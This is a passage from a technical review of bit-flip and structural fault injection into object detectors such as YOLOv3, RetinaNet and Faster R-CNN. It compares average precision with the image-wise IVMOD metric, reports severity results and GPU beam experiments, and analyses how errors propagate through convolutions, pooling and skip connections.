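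Some computations never trigger a hook. Many programs call softmax as a plain function instead of a module, and a fused attention routine computes the scores, the softmax and the weighted sum in one GPU operation. PyTorch's built-in multi-head attention stores its output projection as a module but reads the weights without calling the module, so a hook on that projection never runs. Changing the projection's weights still takes effect.

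In other cases, neither method works. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Diffusers, a library for image generation. One of its functions merges three attention projections into a single new layer but leaves the old ones in the model. The network no longer uses them, so fine-tuning them has no effect. For the same reason, faults injected into them would have no effect, and a campaign would wrongly rate these layers as perfectly robust.

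An extreme fault reveals such inactive sites. For each layer, the experimenter replaces the whole output or weight tensor with large values once and checks whether the network's raw outputs change, rather than the final boxes, because filtering can hide a change. To inject faults into softmax itself, the experimenter can replace the fused routine with separate steps that expose the intermediate values. The rewritten model then needs its own fault-free run, since even adding numbers in a different order can slightly alter the results.

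A weight that keeps its wrong value affects every later run. If no fault is undone, the hundredth run contains a hundred faults, and layers tested late look more vulnerable than those tested early. The program should save the original value and write it back after each run, or flip the same bit again. Subtracting the error instead is unsafe. If a fault adds 1.7 × 10^37 to a weight of 0.05, rounding removes the 0.05, and subtracting the same amount leaves 0. A checksum over all stored numbers, including the running averages in batch normalization, shows whether the model has returned to its original state. A leftover hook also affects later runs, without changing any weight, so the program must remove it too.

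Two runs can differ even without a fault, because some GPU routines add numbers in a varying order and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. The difference is usually tiny but can push a box with a score near 0.05 across RetinaNet's threshold or change which of two overlapping boxes is kept. PyTorch may also select a different routine when the batch size changes. Experimenters can request deterministic routines where they exist, keep the batch size constant, and repeat the fault-free run several times to measure the remaining variation.

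A null fault tests most of this at once. The program runs the entire injection procedure but writes the original value back. With deterministic routines, the detections should be identical to the last bit. Otherwise, the share of images that change sets a lower limit on what the experiment can measure. If null faults changed 0.1% of images, that would be a quarter of the 0.4% that Qutub and colleagues report as their lowest SDC rate. Null faults placed throughout a campaign also reveal weights that were not restored after an earlier fault. They cannot reveal an inactive site, because a hook that never runs also leaves the detections unchanged, so the extreme fault is still necessary.

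### Structural faults

Software mistakes can also corrupt a network. For example, a program that converts a model from one system to another may store the right numbers in the wrong places. This produces a structural fault, which corrupts a whole tensor in an orderly way. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) injected such faults into four vision models, including Faster R-CNN, to test whether an AI agent could find and repair them.

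One example is a convolution whose filters, also known as kernels, are flipped in both axes. Some software slides a filter across the image as it is, while other software flips it first, and a converter can confuse the two conventions. For filters of size $k$ by $k$, the faulty weights are

$$W'_{o,c,u,v} = W_{o,c,\,k-1-u,\,k-1-v}$$

where $o$ is the output channel, $c$ is the input channel, and $u$ and $v$ are the row and column within the filter. A filter that detects vertical edges shows the effect:

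$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 2 & 0 & -2 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \;\rightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 & 1 \\ -2 & 0 & 2 \\ -1 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The original filter gives a positive response where a bright area lies to the left of a dark one, and the flipped filter does so where the bright area lies to the right. If ReLU follows directly, the channel now responds to the opposite edges. Flipping does not change a symmetric filter or a 1 by 1 filter. It only rearranges the weights, so a check for unusually large weights does not detect the fault.

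Li and colleagues also stored weight tensors with their axes in the wrong order, shuffled the input channels of a layer and exchanged the weights of two neighbouring blocks. In Faster R-CNN's head, they changed the order of the box outputs from $(x, y, w, h)$ to $(y, x, h, w)$, which swaps horizontal with vertical position and width with height. Repeating a filter flip, block exchange or box reordering restores the model exactly, but undoing a shuffle of 256 channels requires knowing the original order.

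The injection code closely resembles that for a weight fault, except that it rearranges a whole tensor instead of flipping one bit. The same checks apply, and Li and colleagues ran the equivalent of a null fault by including intact models in 21 of their 183 test runs. In the main experiments, they used the smallest fault extent that lowered the model's score by at least 15%, or the largest available one if none did. For the flipped filters in Faster R-CNN, this meant one layer in two of the test cases and six layers in the third. Because this selection favours damaging faults, the resulting losses cannot be used to estimate how much an average conversion error would lower the score.

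## How changed detections are measured

To measure the effect of an injected fault, experimenters quantify the difference between the boxes a detector outputs with and without the fault. Many studies use average precision (AP), the standard accuracy score for detectors. AP can fall by more than half when faults corrupt only 3% of the images, and it can barely change when each harmful fault makes the detector miss a third of the objects in an image. Counting corrupted images avoids both problems but misses other kinds of damage.

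### How average precision works

Precision is the share of a detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of annotated objects that the detector finds:

$$P = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

Here $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. Both shares depend on the minimum score a box needs to count as a detection. With a lower threshold, the detector usually finds more objects but also reports more false boxes.

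AP combines all thresholds. For each class, the evaluation program collects the boxes from all images and sorts them by score. It then goes down the list, matches each box to an unclaimed object if their IoU is high enough, and updates precision and recall. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) defines AP as a sum of precision values, each weighted by how much recall has grown since the threshold before it:

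$$AP = \sum_{j} P_j\,(R_j - R_{j-1})$$

The index $j$ numbers the thresholds from the highest score down. Precision contributes to the sum only at thresholds where recall rises, which happens when lowering the threshold adds another correctly detected object.

Most programs first smooth the precision-recall curve by interpolation. Under the rule in *False Detection (Positives and Negatives) in Object Detection* (2020), the precision at recall $r$ becomes the highest precision at any recall of $r$ or more. Finally, the program averages the results over all classes. AP50 uses an IoU threshold of 0.5, while the stricter score usually called mAP also averages over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

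Suppose a test set of 1,000 images contains 100 cars and no other class. The intact detector finds 70 of them and produces no false boxes. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.70 and 0 beyond it, so AP is 0.70.

Suppose a detector finds 70 of 100 cars with no false boxes, so its AP is 0.70. A fault then adds 300 false boxes to one image, which contains none of the 70 detected cars. If all 300 score higher than every true box, the precision at the $k$-th true box is $k/(300+k)$, which rises to 70/370, or 0.19, at the last one. Interpolation applies this highest value to every recall up to 0.70, so AP falls to 0.70 × 0.19 = 0.13. If the false boxes all score lower than the true ones, they come after recall has stopped rising, and AP stays at 0.70.

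The result also depends on how many boxes the evaluation program keeps. The standard code for the COCO dataset of everyday photographs keeps at most 100 per image by default, according to *coco evaluation* in the open-source detection library Detectron2. With this limit, the high-scoring false boxes reduce AP to 0.29.

| Change to the detections | AP | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0 |
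| 300 false boxes in one image, scored above all true boxes | 0.13 | 1 |
| The same, with at most 100 boxes per image | 0.29 | 1 |
| 300 false boxes in one image, scored below all true boxes | 0.70 | 1 |
| One false box in each of 300 images, scored above all true boxes | 0.13 | 300 |
| 7 of the 70 detected cars lost in one image | 0.63 | 1 |

### Why AP can mislead in fault injection

The table shows two of Qutub and colleagues' objections to AP. AP depends on the scores of the false boxes, and it pools the objects from all images. One ruined frame and 300 slightly wrong frames can give the same AP, although they have very different consequences for a vehicle that processes a video stream.

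*Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018) isolates the effect of the scores using a single object in a single image. It adds increasing numbers of duplicate boxes, all perfectly aligned and with a score of 100%. AP does not change, because the first box already brings recall to 1. Boxes at random positions would not change AP either, as long as the true box came first.

Averaging AP over classes can magnify the effect of errors in rare classes, because every class has equal weight. If a fault adds 20 high-scoring false boxes to a class with 500 objects, all of them detected, the AP of that class falls from 1 to 0.96. In a class with five objects, all detected, 20 such boxes reduce it to 0.20.

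*Synthetica* (2024), a paper on robot perception, traces the tolerance of average precision (AP) for false positives to the metric's origin in information retrieval. A person can easily scroll past a few bad search results, but a robot that tries to interact with an object that isn't there may cause damage.

One remedy is to calculate precision and recall from the total counts for each class, as *False Detection (Positives and Negatives) in Object Detection* also describes. In the example with 300 false boxes in one image, precision is then 0.19 and recall 0.70, regardless of the false boxes' confidence scores. This method removes the dependence on ranking but still pools all images.

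Low-scoring ghost objects are not always dangerous. *An Automotive Case Study on the Limits* (2023) notes that YOLO by default treats only boxes with a confidence above 50% as real objects, and that the driving software Apollo uses similar thresholds. Such a system would discard a ghost with a score of 0.2, so it would not matter that AP leaves it out too. But the ghosts that bit flips create in YOLOv3 usually have scores close to 1, so a score threshold gives little protection against them.

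### Counting corrupted images with IVMOD

Qutub and colleagues propose the Image-wise Vulnerability Metric for Object Detection (IVMOD), which measures the share of image inferences in which a fault changes the number of false detections or missed objects.

Before matching predicted boxes to annotated objects in each image, the evaluation program clips boxes that extend beyond the image edge. It assigns a penalty to every possible pair of a box and an object, with lower penalties for larger overlaps. Pairs with an IoU below 0.5 or with different classes get the maximum penalty. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for optimal pairing, then finds the combination with the lowest total penalty. Each resulting pair counts as a true positive, unless it has the maximum penalty, in which case it counts as both a false positive and a false negative. Unpaired boxes are false positives, and unpaired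 objects are false negatives.

Matching boxes with the Hungarian algorithm can give a different result from AP's score-based matching. Suppose two parked cars, A and B, partly overlap. Box 1 has an IoU of 0.60 with A and 0.55 with B, while box 2 has an IoU of 0.70 with A and 0.30 with B. If box 1 has the higher score, AP's procedure assigns it to A, and box 2 has no match. The Hungarian algorithm assigns box 1 to B and box 2 to A, so both cars count as detected. With AP's procedure, a fault that only reversed the order of the scores would appear to repair a detection.

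After matching, the program compares the counts from the faulty run with those from the fault-free run:

$$\mathrm{IVMOD_{SDC}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\big(FP_i^{\mathrm{orig}} \neq FP_i^{\mathrm{corr}} \,\lor\, FN_i^{\mathrm{orig}} \neq FN_i^{\mathrm{corr}}\big) \land \neg \mathrm{Inf}_i \land \neg \mathrm{NaN}_i\Big]$$

$$\mathrm{IVMOD_{DUE}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\mathrm{Inf}_i \lor \mathrm{NaN}_i\big]$$

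$N$ is the number of image inferences, "orig" refers to the fault-free run, and "corr" refers to the faulty one. Each bracket equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. The formula needs no separate term for true positives, because a lost true positive always adds a false negative.

In the example with 100 cars, 300 false boxes in one of the 1,000 images give an IVMOD SDC rate of 0.1%, regardless of the boxes' scores. One false box in each of 300 images gives a rate of 30%.

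### How bad is a corrupted image?

An image with one ghost and an image with 300 ghosts contribute equally to IVMOD. Qutub and colleagues therefore measure severity separately, using only the images that faults silently corrupted. They calculate the number of added false boxes and the share of true detections lost:

$$\Delta FP = FP^{\mathrm{corr}} - FP^{\mathrm{orig}}, \qquad \Delta FN_n = \frac{TP^{\mathrm{orig}} - TP^{\mathrm{corr}}}{TP^{\mathrm{orig}}}$$

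They also compare the average score and size of all boxes before and after the fault. Neither shows how much of the scene the changes affect, since many ghosts may lie on top of one another while a single one can fill the picture. For this, they mark every pixel that lies inside at least one box. If $D_{\mathrm{orig}}$ and $D_{\mathrm{corr}}$ are the sets of marked pixels in the two runs, the wrongly occupied and vacated areas are

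$$A_{FP} = \frac{|D_{\mathrm{corr}} \setminus D_{\mathrm{orig}}|}{A_{\mathrm{image}}}, \qquad A_{FN} = \frac{|D_{\mathrm{orig}} \setminus D_{\mathrm{corr}}|}{|D_{\mathrm{orig}}|}$$

The percentages of newly covered and vacated pixels have different denominators. Suppose the intact detector's boxes cover 100,000 pixels of a 500,000-pixel image. With a fault, the boxes cover 250,000 pixels, including 60,000 of the original 100,000. The 190,000 newly covered pixels are 38% of the image, and the 40,000 vacated pixels are 40% of the originally detected area.

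### Results for YOLOv3, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN

Qutub and colleagues' 2022 experiments remain a useful reference for whole detectors because they report AP, IVMOD and severity together. The team tested YOLOv3 on COCO and the driving datasets KITTI and Lyft; Faster R-CNN on COCO and KITTI; and RetinaNet on COCO. They injected faults only into convolutional layers, in campaigns of 50,000 single-bit flips.

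Activation faults silently corrupted 0.4% to 1.8% of image inferences, and weight faults 1.5% to 4.2%. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* reports the highest rate for weight faults in RetinaNet on COCO. On average, a random weight flip was about twice as likely to cause a silent corruption as a random activation flip.

The change in AP can differ greatly from the share of images with corrupted detections. With one weight fault per inference, the AP50 of YOLOv3 on KITTI fell from 89.4% to 34.4%, although only 3.2% of the images had corrupted detections. For Faster R-CNN, AP50 changed by at most about 0.8% in any experiment, although weight faults corrupted detections in 1.5% to 1.8% of images and activation faults did so in 0.4% to 0.7%.

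The severity results, averaged over all silently corrupted images, explain the contrast. The arrows point from the fault-free run to the faulty run.

| Detector and dataset | Fault in | Added false boxes | True detections lost | Mean score | Mean box size (1,000 pixels) | Image wrongly occupied | Detected area vacated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, COCO | Activation | 333 | 42.2% | 0.52 → 0.99 | 11.2 → 4.3 | 36.8% | 4.0% |
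| YOLOv3, COCO | Weight | 198 | 23.3% | 0.53 → 1.00 | 12.1 → 5.5 | 40.1% | 15.1% |
| YOLOv3, KITTI | Activation | 36 | 41.3% | 0.51 → 0.99 | 2.3 → 34.5 | 62.5% | 5.1% |
| YOLOv3, KITTI | Weight | 59 | 21.7% | 0.52 → 1.00 | 2.5 → 21.4 | 81.0% | 2.5% |
| YOLOv3, Lyft | Activation | 174 | 46.6% | 0.65 → 0.99 | 7.3 → 17.8 | 59.8% | 4.8% |
| YOLOv3, Lyft | Weight | 145 | 21.3% | 0.65 → 1.00 | 6.9 → 30.8 | 79.1% | 6.8% |
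| RetinaNet, COCO | Activation | 33 | 16.1% | 0.11 → 0.79 | 20.3 → 5.6 | 0.7% | 53.1% |
| RetinaNet, COCO | Weight | 7 | 4.0% | 0.11 → 0.62 | 19.8 → 7.9 | 1.5% | 42.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | Activation | 0 | 25.3% | 0.73 → 0.73 | 18.6 → 17.0 | 1.7% | 41.1% |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | Weight | 0 | 9.6% | 0.73 → 0.72 | 15.0 → 10.0 | 0.3% | 77.8% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | Activation | 0 | 33.3% | 0.89 → 0.90 | 6.8 → 6.3 | 0.0% | 39.8% |
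| Faster R-CNN, KITTI | Weight | 0 | 29.6% | 0.88 → 0.89 | 5.0 → 4.9 | 0.0% | 85.8% |

Weight faults in YOLOv3 on KITTI added an average of 59 false boxes to each corrupted image. If 32 of 1,000 images are corrupted, that makes about 1,900 false boxes, most with scores near 1. They rank above most of the correct detections, as in the second row of the worked example.

Almost all of Faster R-CNN's failures were lost objects. Activation faults on KITTI corrupted 0.7% of images and erased a third of the true detections in those images. If all images contain about the same number of objects, this is 0.2% of all detections, too few to change AP noticeably. Each affected image could still be missing several vehicles.

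The number of ghosts is also an incomplete measure of harm. Weight faults in YOLOv3 created more than three times as many ghosts on COCO as on KITTI, but the ghosts on KITTI covered twice as much of the image. In several other cases, the average box became smaller, partly because some faults produced boxes with no width or height. Most of YOLOv3's ghosts either had both the wrong class and the wrong position or matched no object. Hardly any had only the class or only the position wrong.

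The vacated area is harder to interpret than the number of lost detections. For YOLOv3, it is small even when faults erased over 40% of the true detections, probably because large ghost detections cover where the lost boxes were. For Faster R-CNN on KITTI, weight faults erased 30% of the true detections but vacated 86% of the detected area, while the average box size hardly changed. These figures are difficult to reconcile, so the number of lost detections is a safer basis for comparing detectors.

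Qutub and colleagues suggest combining probability and severity to estimate the risk for a particular use. A random weight flip in RetinaNet on COCO had a 4.2% chance of silently corrupting an image's detections, and each corruption added seven false boxes on average, or about 0.3 per flip. For YOLOv3 on KITTI, the chance was 3.2% and the average was 59 false boxes, or about 1.9 per flip. YOLOv3 therefore produced about six times as many false boxes per flip, despite its lower chance of corruption.

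### Stuck bits in a video

A ghost in a single frame may do little harm, because driving software usually tracks objects over time and can disregard one that disappears immediately. But a permanent fault can produce the same error in frame after frame. Qutub and colleagues tested this with YOLOv3 on a Lyft video of 126 frames (about four seconds at 30 frames per second). They injected 1,000 stuck-at-1 faults into activations and another 1,000 into weights, one at a time, and kept each in place for the whole video.

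A simple tracker then checked for persistent errors. It marked a pixel as persistently occupied if ghost boxes had covered it in at least 10 of the last 15 frames (half a second). It also searched within 50 pixels to allow for ghost boxes that moved. It applied a similar rule to areas where the detector kept missing objects.

Rescaled to all 32 bits, the rates of faults that produced a persistent ghost of any size were 1.8% for activations and 3.0% for weights. For ghosts that covered more than 15% of the image, the rates were 0.9% and 2.9%. Weight faults that caused any ghost therefore almost always caused a large one, and nearly all of these faults were in the top exponent bit. Holding this bit of a weight at 1 had a 96% chance of causing a persistent ghost area of more than 81% of the image. Since it is one bit in 32, this alone accounts for the overall rate of 3.0%.

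Persistent misses were much less common. The paper is inconsistent about their extent. It reports maximum losses of 63% and 64% in different summaries, and a peak of about 96% when discussing an example.

These results come from one detector and one short scene. The tracker also follows pixels instead of objects. If different ghosts cover the same part of the road in successive frames, it reports a persistent obstacle, whereas a tracker that checks for consistent positions, sizes and classes might reject them. This difference matters less when the ghosts fill most of the picture, because a planner then has hardly any free road to use.

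### What IVMOD misses, and later versions

IVMOD counts an image as corrupted even when a fault corrects the detector's mistake, which Qutub and colleagues accept because they found the effect to be minor. In *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023) avoided this by counting an image only if the number of false or missed objects increased. With 100 faults on each of 100 images, they found SDC rates of about 1% to 3% for hardware faults in three one-stage detectors (YOLOv3, RetinaNet and SSD) and two image classifiers. These rates are similar to Qutub and colleagues' 2022 rates, which suggests that counting corrected mistakes had not inflated the earlier results much. The comparison is rough because detectors with the same name differed between the studies. For example, YOLOv3's fault-free AP50 on KITTI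 was 89.4% in 2022 and 72.8% in 2023.

Errors can also cancel out. If a fault removes one ghost detection and creates another elsewhere in the same image, the counts stay the same, so neither IVMOD nor its one-sided version registers a change.

A box can also move without affecting IVMOD. If it coincides with its object, a sideways shift by a quarter of its width lowers the IoU to 0.6, and the box still counts as correct. A much smaller shift that lowers the IoU from 0.51 to 0.49 adds both a false positive and a miss. Reporting the change in IoU for boxes that match in both runs would reveal the shifts that leave IVMOD unchanged. Ruospo and colleagues' rule for Tiny YOLO, which counts a movement of more than 5% as unsafe, detects them only for the top-ranked box.

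IVMOD weights all objects equally, so a pedestrian in front of the car counts as much as a vehicle parked far away. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* proposes an object criticality model that weights errors by the object's distance, whether it is on a collision course, and the time to a possible collision. These weights would make the measure better reflect actual danger, but they require movement and distance data that a set of annotated photographs does not provide.

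The detector's score threshold also matters. Without a fault, RetinaNet's boxes had an average score of only 0.11, so an application with a threshold of 0.5 would discard many of them. Some changes that raise RetinaNet's SDC rate may therefore never reach the driving software. Experimenters can test this if they store every box with its score, as PyTorchALFI does, because they can then apply another threshold or definition of SDC without repeating the injections.

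Syed and colleagues extended IVMOD to transformer detectors in 2024 and merged SDCs and DUEs into a single rate of faulty detections. For Lite-DETR, this rate was 4.5% in one experiment with activation faults. It seems high beside the 2022 results because the experiment flipped only the nine highest bits. If flips in the other 23 bits are harmless, the rate over all 32 bits would be about 1.3%, well within the earlier range for activation faults. AP50 fell less than it had for YOLOv3. With weight faults, DINO-DETR's AP50 on KITTI dropped from 86.9% to 81.6%.

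All these results assume flipped bits in stored weights or activations, mostly one at a time. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated a production-class GPU at the level of its logic gates and found that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip patterns. A silent data corruption (SDC) rate measured with single flips is therefore the probability of damage given that kind of error, and doesn't predict the rate on a real chip.

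### Tolerable and critical errors in GPU experiments

Studies that test detectors on physical GPUs often divide silent corruptions into tolerable and critical errors. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* defines an error as tolerable if it changes the last layer's output but not which objects the network detects or how it classifies them, and as critical if it partly or entirely changes the detections. The study exposed GPUs to a neutron beam and measured the share of silent corruptions that were critical, in some cases both with and without error-correcting codes in the chip's memories.

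| Detector | Critical share without ECC | Critical share with ECC |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | 8% | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5% | 25% |
| YOLOv3, FP16 | Not tested | 21% |
| YOLOv3, FP32 | Not tested | 27% |

The higher shares with ECC do not mean that error correction made the detectors less safe. Suppose that 8 of 100 silent corruptions are critical and that ECC removes 87 tolerable ones. The same 8 critical errors then make up about 61% of the remaining 13. According to the study, ECC removes many memory errors that the network would have tolerated, while the remaining errors, from computing and control units, often corrupt many values at once.

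SDC and DUE mean different things in the beam experiments and in IVMOD. In the beam experiments, any undetected change in the output is an SDC, even a tolerable one, whereas under IVMOD a change that leaves the counts intact is benign. An IVMOD SDC rate is therefore closer to the beam experiments' rate of critical errors than to their total SDC rate. A DUE in the beam experiments is a crash or a hang. If a calculation produces NaN but the program finishes normally, a resulting output error is an SDC under the beam experiments' definition but a DUE under IVMOD's.

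Whether an error is tolerable also depends on the system that uses the boxes. If that system accepts every box with a score above 0.5, a drop from 0.55 to 0.45 removes the object, but a drop from 0.8 to 0.7 does not. A smaller error in the last layer can therefore be more serious than a larger one if it moves the score below the threshold.

How often a detector fails depends on how often faults occur as well as how likely each fault is to cause harm. Dos Santos, Navaux and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of reduced precision in the reliability of deep neural networks*, injected faults into GPU registers and found that reduced precision made a fault more likely to affect detection. In their neutron-beam experiments, however, half precision reduced YOLOv3's error rate by up to a factor of two. They attribute the improvement to the smaller exposed chip area and faster computation, which give neutrons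 fewer chances to cause a fault.

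## Errors in the backbone and feature maps

An error in the backbone passes through dozens of layers before it can change a bounding box. Along the way, it spreads across the feature maps and may grow, shrink or disappear. The layout of the layers limits how far it can spread, but whether it still affects the detections depends largely on its magnitude.

### How far an error spreads

A 3 by 3 convolution with stride 1, which moves its filters one position at a time, computes

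$$y_{o,i,j} = \sum_{c}\sum_{u=-1}^{1}\sum_{v=-1}^{1} W_{o,c,u,v}\,x_{c,\,i+u,\,j+v}$$

where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output, $o$ and $c$ are the output and input channels, and $i$ and $j$ are the row and column. Suppose a fault adds an error $\delta$ to one input activation. Nine positions in every output channel use that activation, and the error at each of them is $\delta$ times a weight. The next layer widens the affected square from 3 by 3 to 5 by 5 positions, and after $n$ layers it contains at most $(2n+1)^2$ positions. Ten layers give 441 positions, about 7% of an 80 by 80 map, in all channels. On a 20 by 20 map, the same square covers everything if the fault is in the centre.

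Real backbones differ from this simple stack. YOLOv3's backbone alternates 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which mix the channels without spreading an error to new positions. A layer with stride 2 halves the width and height of the map, so each 3 by 3 layer after it extends the error twice as far, measured in image pixels.

A weight fault starts much wider. If it adds $\delta$ to the weight $W_{o,c,u,v}$, output channel $o$ changes at every position by

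$$\Delta y_{o,i,j} = \delta\,x_{c,\,i+u,\,j+v}$$

The error is a scaled and slightly shifted copy of input channel $c$, so it is zero only where that channel is zero. The next layer combines all channels, which spreads the error to each of its output channels. The table gives the largest possible number of wrong values for an 80 by 80 map with 256 channels in every layer.

| Output | Activation fault | Weight fault |
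|---|---|---|
| Faulty layer | 1 | 6,400 |
| One layer later | 2,304 | 1,638,400 |
| Two layers later | 6,400 | 1,638,400 |
| Ten layers later | 112,896 | 1,638,400 |

This difference fits the results of Qutub and colleagues. On all three datasets they used to test YOLOv3, ghosts from weight faults covered more of the image than ghosts from activation faults.

These counts don't show how strong the error is. An error of 1 that passes through ten weights of 0.05 shrinks to about 10^-13, whereas an error of 5.5 × 10^19 is still about 5 million. The error also has many more routes to the middle of the square than to its edges. After ten layers, one route leads to each corner and about 80 million lead to the centre, not counting the different channels. A small error therefore fades towards the edges, while an enormous one can fill the square.

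### What other operations do to an error

Between the convolutions, other operations treat errors differently depending on their size and sign.

| Operation | Large positive error | Large negative error | Small error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Passes unchanged | Value becomes zero | Passes if the value is positive |
| Leaky ReLU with slope 0.1 | Passes unchanged | Shrinks to a tenth | Passes or shrinks to a tenth |
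| Max pooling | Replaces the correct maximum | Disappears, along with the correct value | Passes only if it affects the maximum |
| Batch normalization with stored statistics | Scales by a fixed factor | Scales by a fixed factor | Scales by a fixed factor |
| Skip connection | Dominates the sum | Dominates the sum | Passes, but the intact branch may outweigh it |
| Neck | Spreads to other scales | Spreads to other scales | Spreads, mixed with intact features |

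ReLU sets large negative errors to zero, but the next convolution produces new ones. It multiplies a large positive activation by positive weights in some output channels and negative weights in others. After the next ReLU, the first group of channels has enormous values at the affected positions and the second has zeros, so a single large activation also erases correct information. YOLOv3 uses leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by 0.1 instead of setting them to zero, so both groups keep enormous values.

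Batch normalization computes

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}} + \beta$$

for each channel, where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are a mean and a variance, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned numbers, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. During inference, a detector normally uses a mean and variance stored during training. The operation is then a fixed rescaling. With $\gamma = 1$ and a stored standard deviation of 0.5, it doubles every error in the channel.

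If the layer instead calculated its statistics from the current image, one enormous value among 6,400 would inflate the standard deviation. The layer would then shrink that value to about 80 and squeeze all the correct values to almost the same number. Using stored statistics avoids squeezing the correct values, but leaves the erroneous one enormous.

A skip connection adds a block's input to the output of its layers, $y = x + F(x)$. An error in $x$ therefore continues at full size even if the layers inside $F$ would have removed it. An error that arises inside $F$ leaves $x$ intact, which limits the effect of small errors, but a large error overwhelms $x$ in the sum. A ResNet backbone applies ReLU after the addition, so a large negative error sets the result to zero and erases the features from $x$ too.

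The neck carries errors between scales. RetinaNet enlarges each coarse map to twice its width and height and adds it to the next finer one. One wrong value on the map with one position per 32 pixels becomes four wrong values on the next map and 16 on the finest, and 3 by 3 filters then widen the affected areas. RetinaNet also computes its two coarsest levels from the end of the backbone, so an error there can reach all five levels. An error in the neck layers that serve only the finest level stays in that level and mainly affects small objects. YOLOv3 stacks the enlarged map beside the finer one as extra channels instead of adding the two, so the intact features stay separate from the wrong ones until the next convolution.

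### Layer-by-layer results for YOLO

By these rules, pooling should remove some errors, and an early experiment found signs of this. In *Kernel and layer vulnerability factor to evaluate object detection reliability in GPUs*, Fernandes dos Santos, Carro and Rech (2018) defined the layer vulnerability factor (LVF) as the number of SDCs divided by the number of faults injected into a layer. They ran the first version of YOLO on street scenes with pedestrians, using an NVIDIA K20 GPU, and used SASSIFI to corrupt instruction results and registers.

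The LVF fell in the layers before each of the four max-pooling layers and rose again after it. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues attribute this to pooling, which discards three quarters of the values. A large positive error always survives max pooling, so this explanation works only if many of the errors were small or negative. Most of the GPU errors that Bolchini and colleagues measured were smaller than 1, which supports this.

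Faults at the inputs of YOLO's two fully connected layers caused no SDCs. The differences between neighbouring convolutional layers are less certain. The experiment injected at least 5,000 faults of each kind across 32 layers. If 5,000 faults were spread evenly, each layer would receive about 156, and its LVF would have a margin of error of up to 8 percentage points. The LVF also includes every change to the output, even those that leave the detected pedestrians the same.

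YOLOv3's backbone shrinks its feature maps with stride-2 convolutions instead of max pooling. Passarello (2023), in *A novel approach for error modeling in a Cross-Layer Reliability Analysis*, studied it with an extended version of CLASSES, the simulator by Bolchini and colleagues. Passarello first used NVBitFI on a recent NVIDIA GPU to replace instruction results with random bits during single operations. Some faults affected one thread, and others affected a warp, a group of 32 threads that run together. The simulator then wrote the resulting error patterns into individual layers of YOLOv3 while the network processed 300 COCO images. An error counted as critical if it caused at least one false or missed detection compared with the fault-free run.

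For ordinary convolutions, the share of critical errors stayed at around 33% for single-thread faults and 75% for warp faults up to layer 61 of the 106-layer network, then fell almost steadily. A connection carries the backbone's features from layer 61 directly to the part of the network that detects medium-sized objects. Errors in later backbone layers leave these features intact, which may explain the decline. The number of remaining convolutions doesn't seem to be the deciding factor, because the share of critical errors did not fall between the first layer and layer 61.

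Faults outside the detection blocks mostly caused missed objects. Precision relative to the fault-free run was close to 95%, while recall was much lower. Qutub and colleagues, by contrast, found hundreds of ghosts per corrupted image for activation faults in YOLOv3 on COCO. This may be partly because the studies define failure differently. Qutub and colleagues put images with NaN or infinite values in a separate category, whereas Passarello counts the resulting empty detections as missed objects. The fault models also differ, and random bits in a GPU thread produce different errors from a single flipped bit in a finished activation.

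### Which operations are vulnerable

Passarello's first step measures how often a fault corrupts an operation's output, and the second measures how often a corrupted output changes the detections. Multiplying these two rates gives a rough chance that a fault in the operation is critical. The table shows the results for single-thread faults, averaged over YOLOv3's layers from layer 13 onwards. Convolution appears twice because GPU libraries can compute it in several ways, for example as a matrix multiplication or with a fast Fourier transform (FFT).

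| Operation | Faults that corrupt the output | Corrupted outputs that are critical | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution, matrix multiplication | 24% | about 25% | about 6% |
| Convolution, FFT | 47% | about 58% | about 27% |
| Batch normalization | 41% | 25% | about 10% |
| ReLU | 4% | 29% | about 1% |

A corrupted ReLU output is at least as dangerous as a corrupted output from an ordinary convolution, but a fault during ReLU rarely corrupts anything. The products are approximate because the first step used feature maps of various sizes, most of them smaller than YOLOv3's early maps. They also do not account for how long each operation runs. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues reported that convolutions took 91% of the running time in the older YOLO network, so most random faults there would occur during a convolution.

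A fault is more than four times as likely to be critical when convolution uses the FFT as when it uses matrix multiplication, although both methods compute the same layer with the same weights. The FFT method converts the feature map into frequencies, multiplies them, and converts the result back. Each frequency contributes to many positions, so one wrong intermediate value can spread over an entire channel. With the FFT, more than half the values in each affected channel were wrong in 86% of the tensors that single-thread faults corrupted. With matrix multiplication, 76% of the corrupted tensors contained only one wrong value.

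The limit of nine positions per layer therefore applies to an error in a finished feature map. A fault during the convolution can spread further within the same layer, depending on the software. Another method, Winograd convolution, reduces the number of multiplications by transforming small blocks of the map. For warp faults, 77% of the corrupted outputs with Winograd were critical, compared with 55% with matrix multiplication. Two campaigns on the same detector can thus rank its layers differently if their GPU libraries use different convolution methods.

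### Size and extent of the errors

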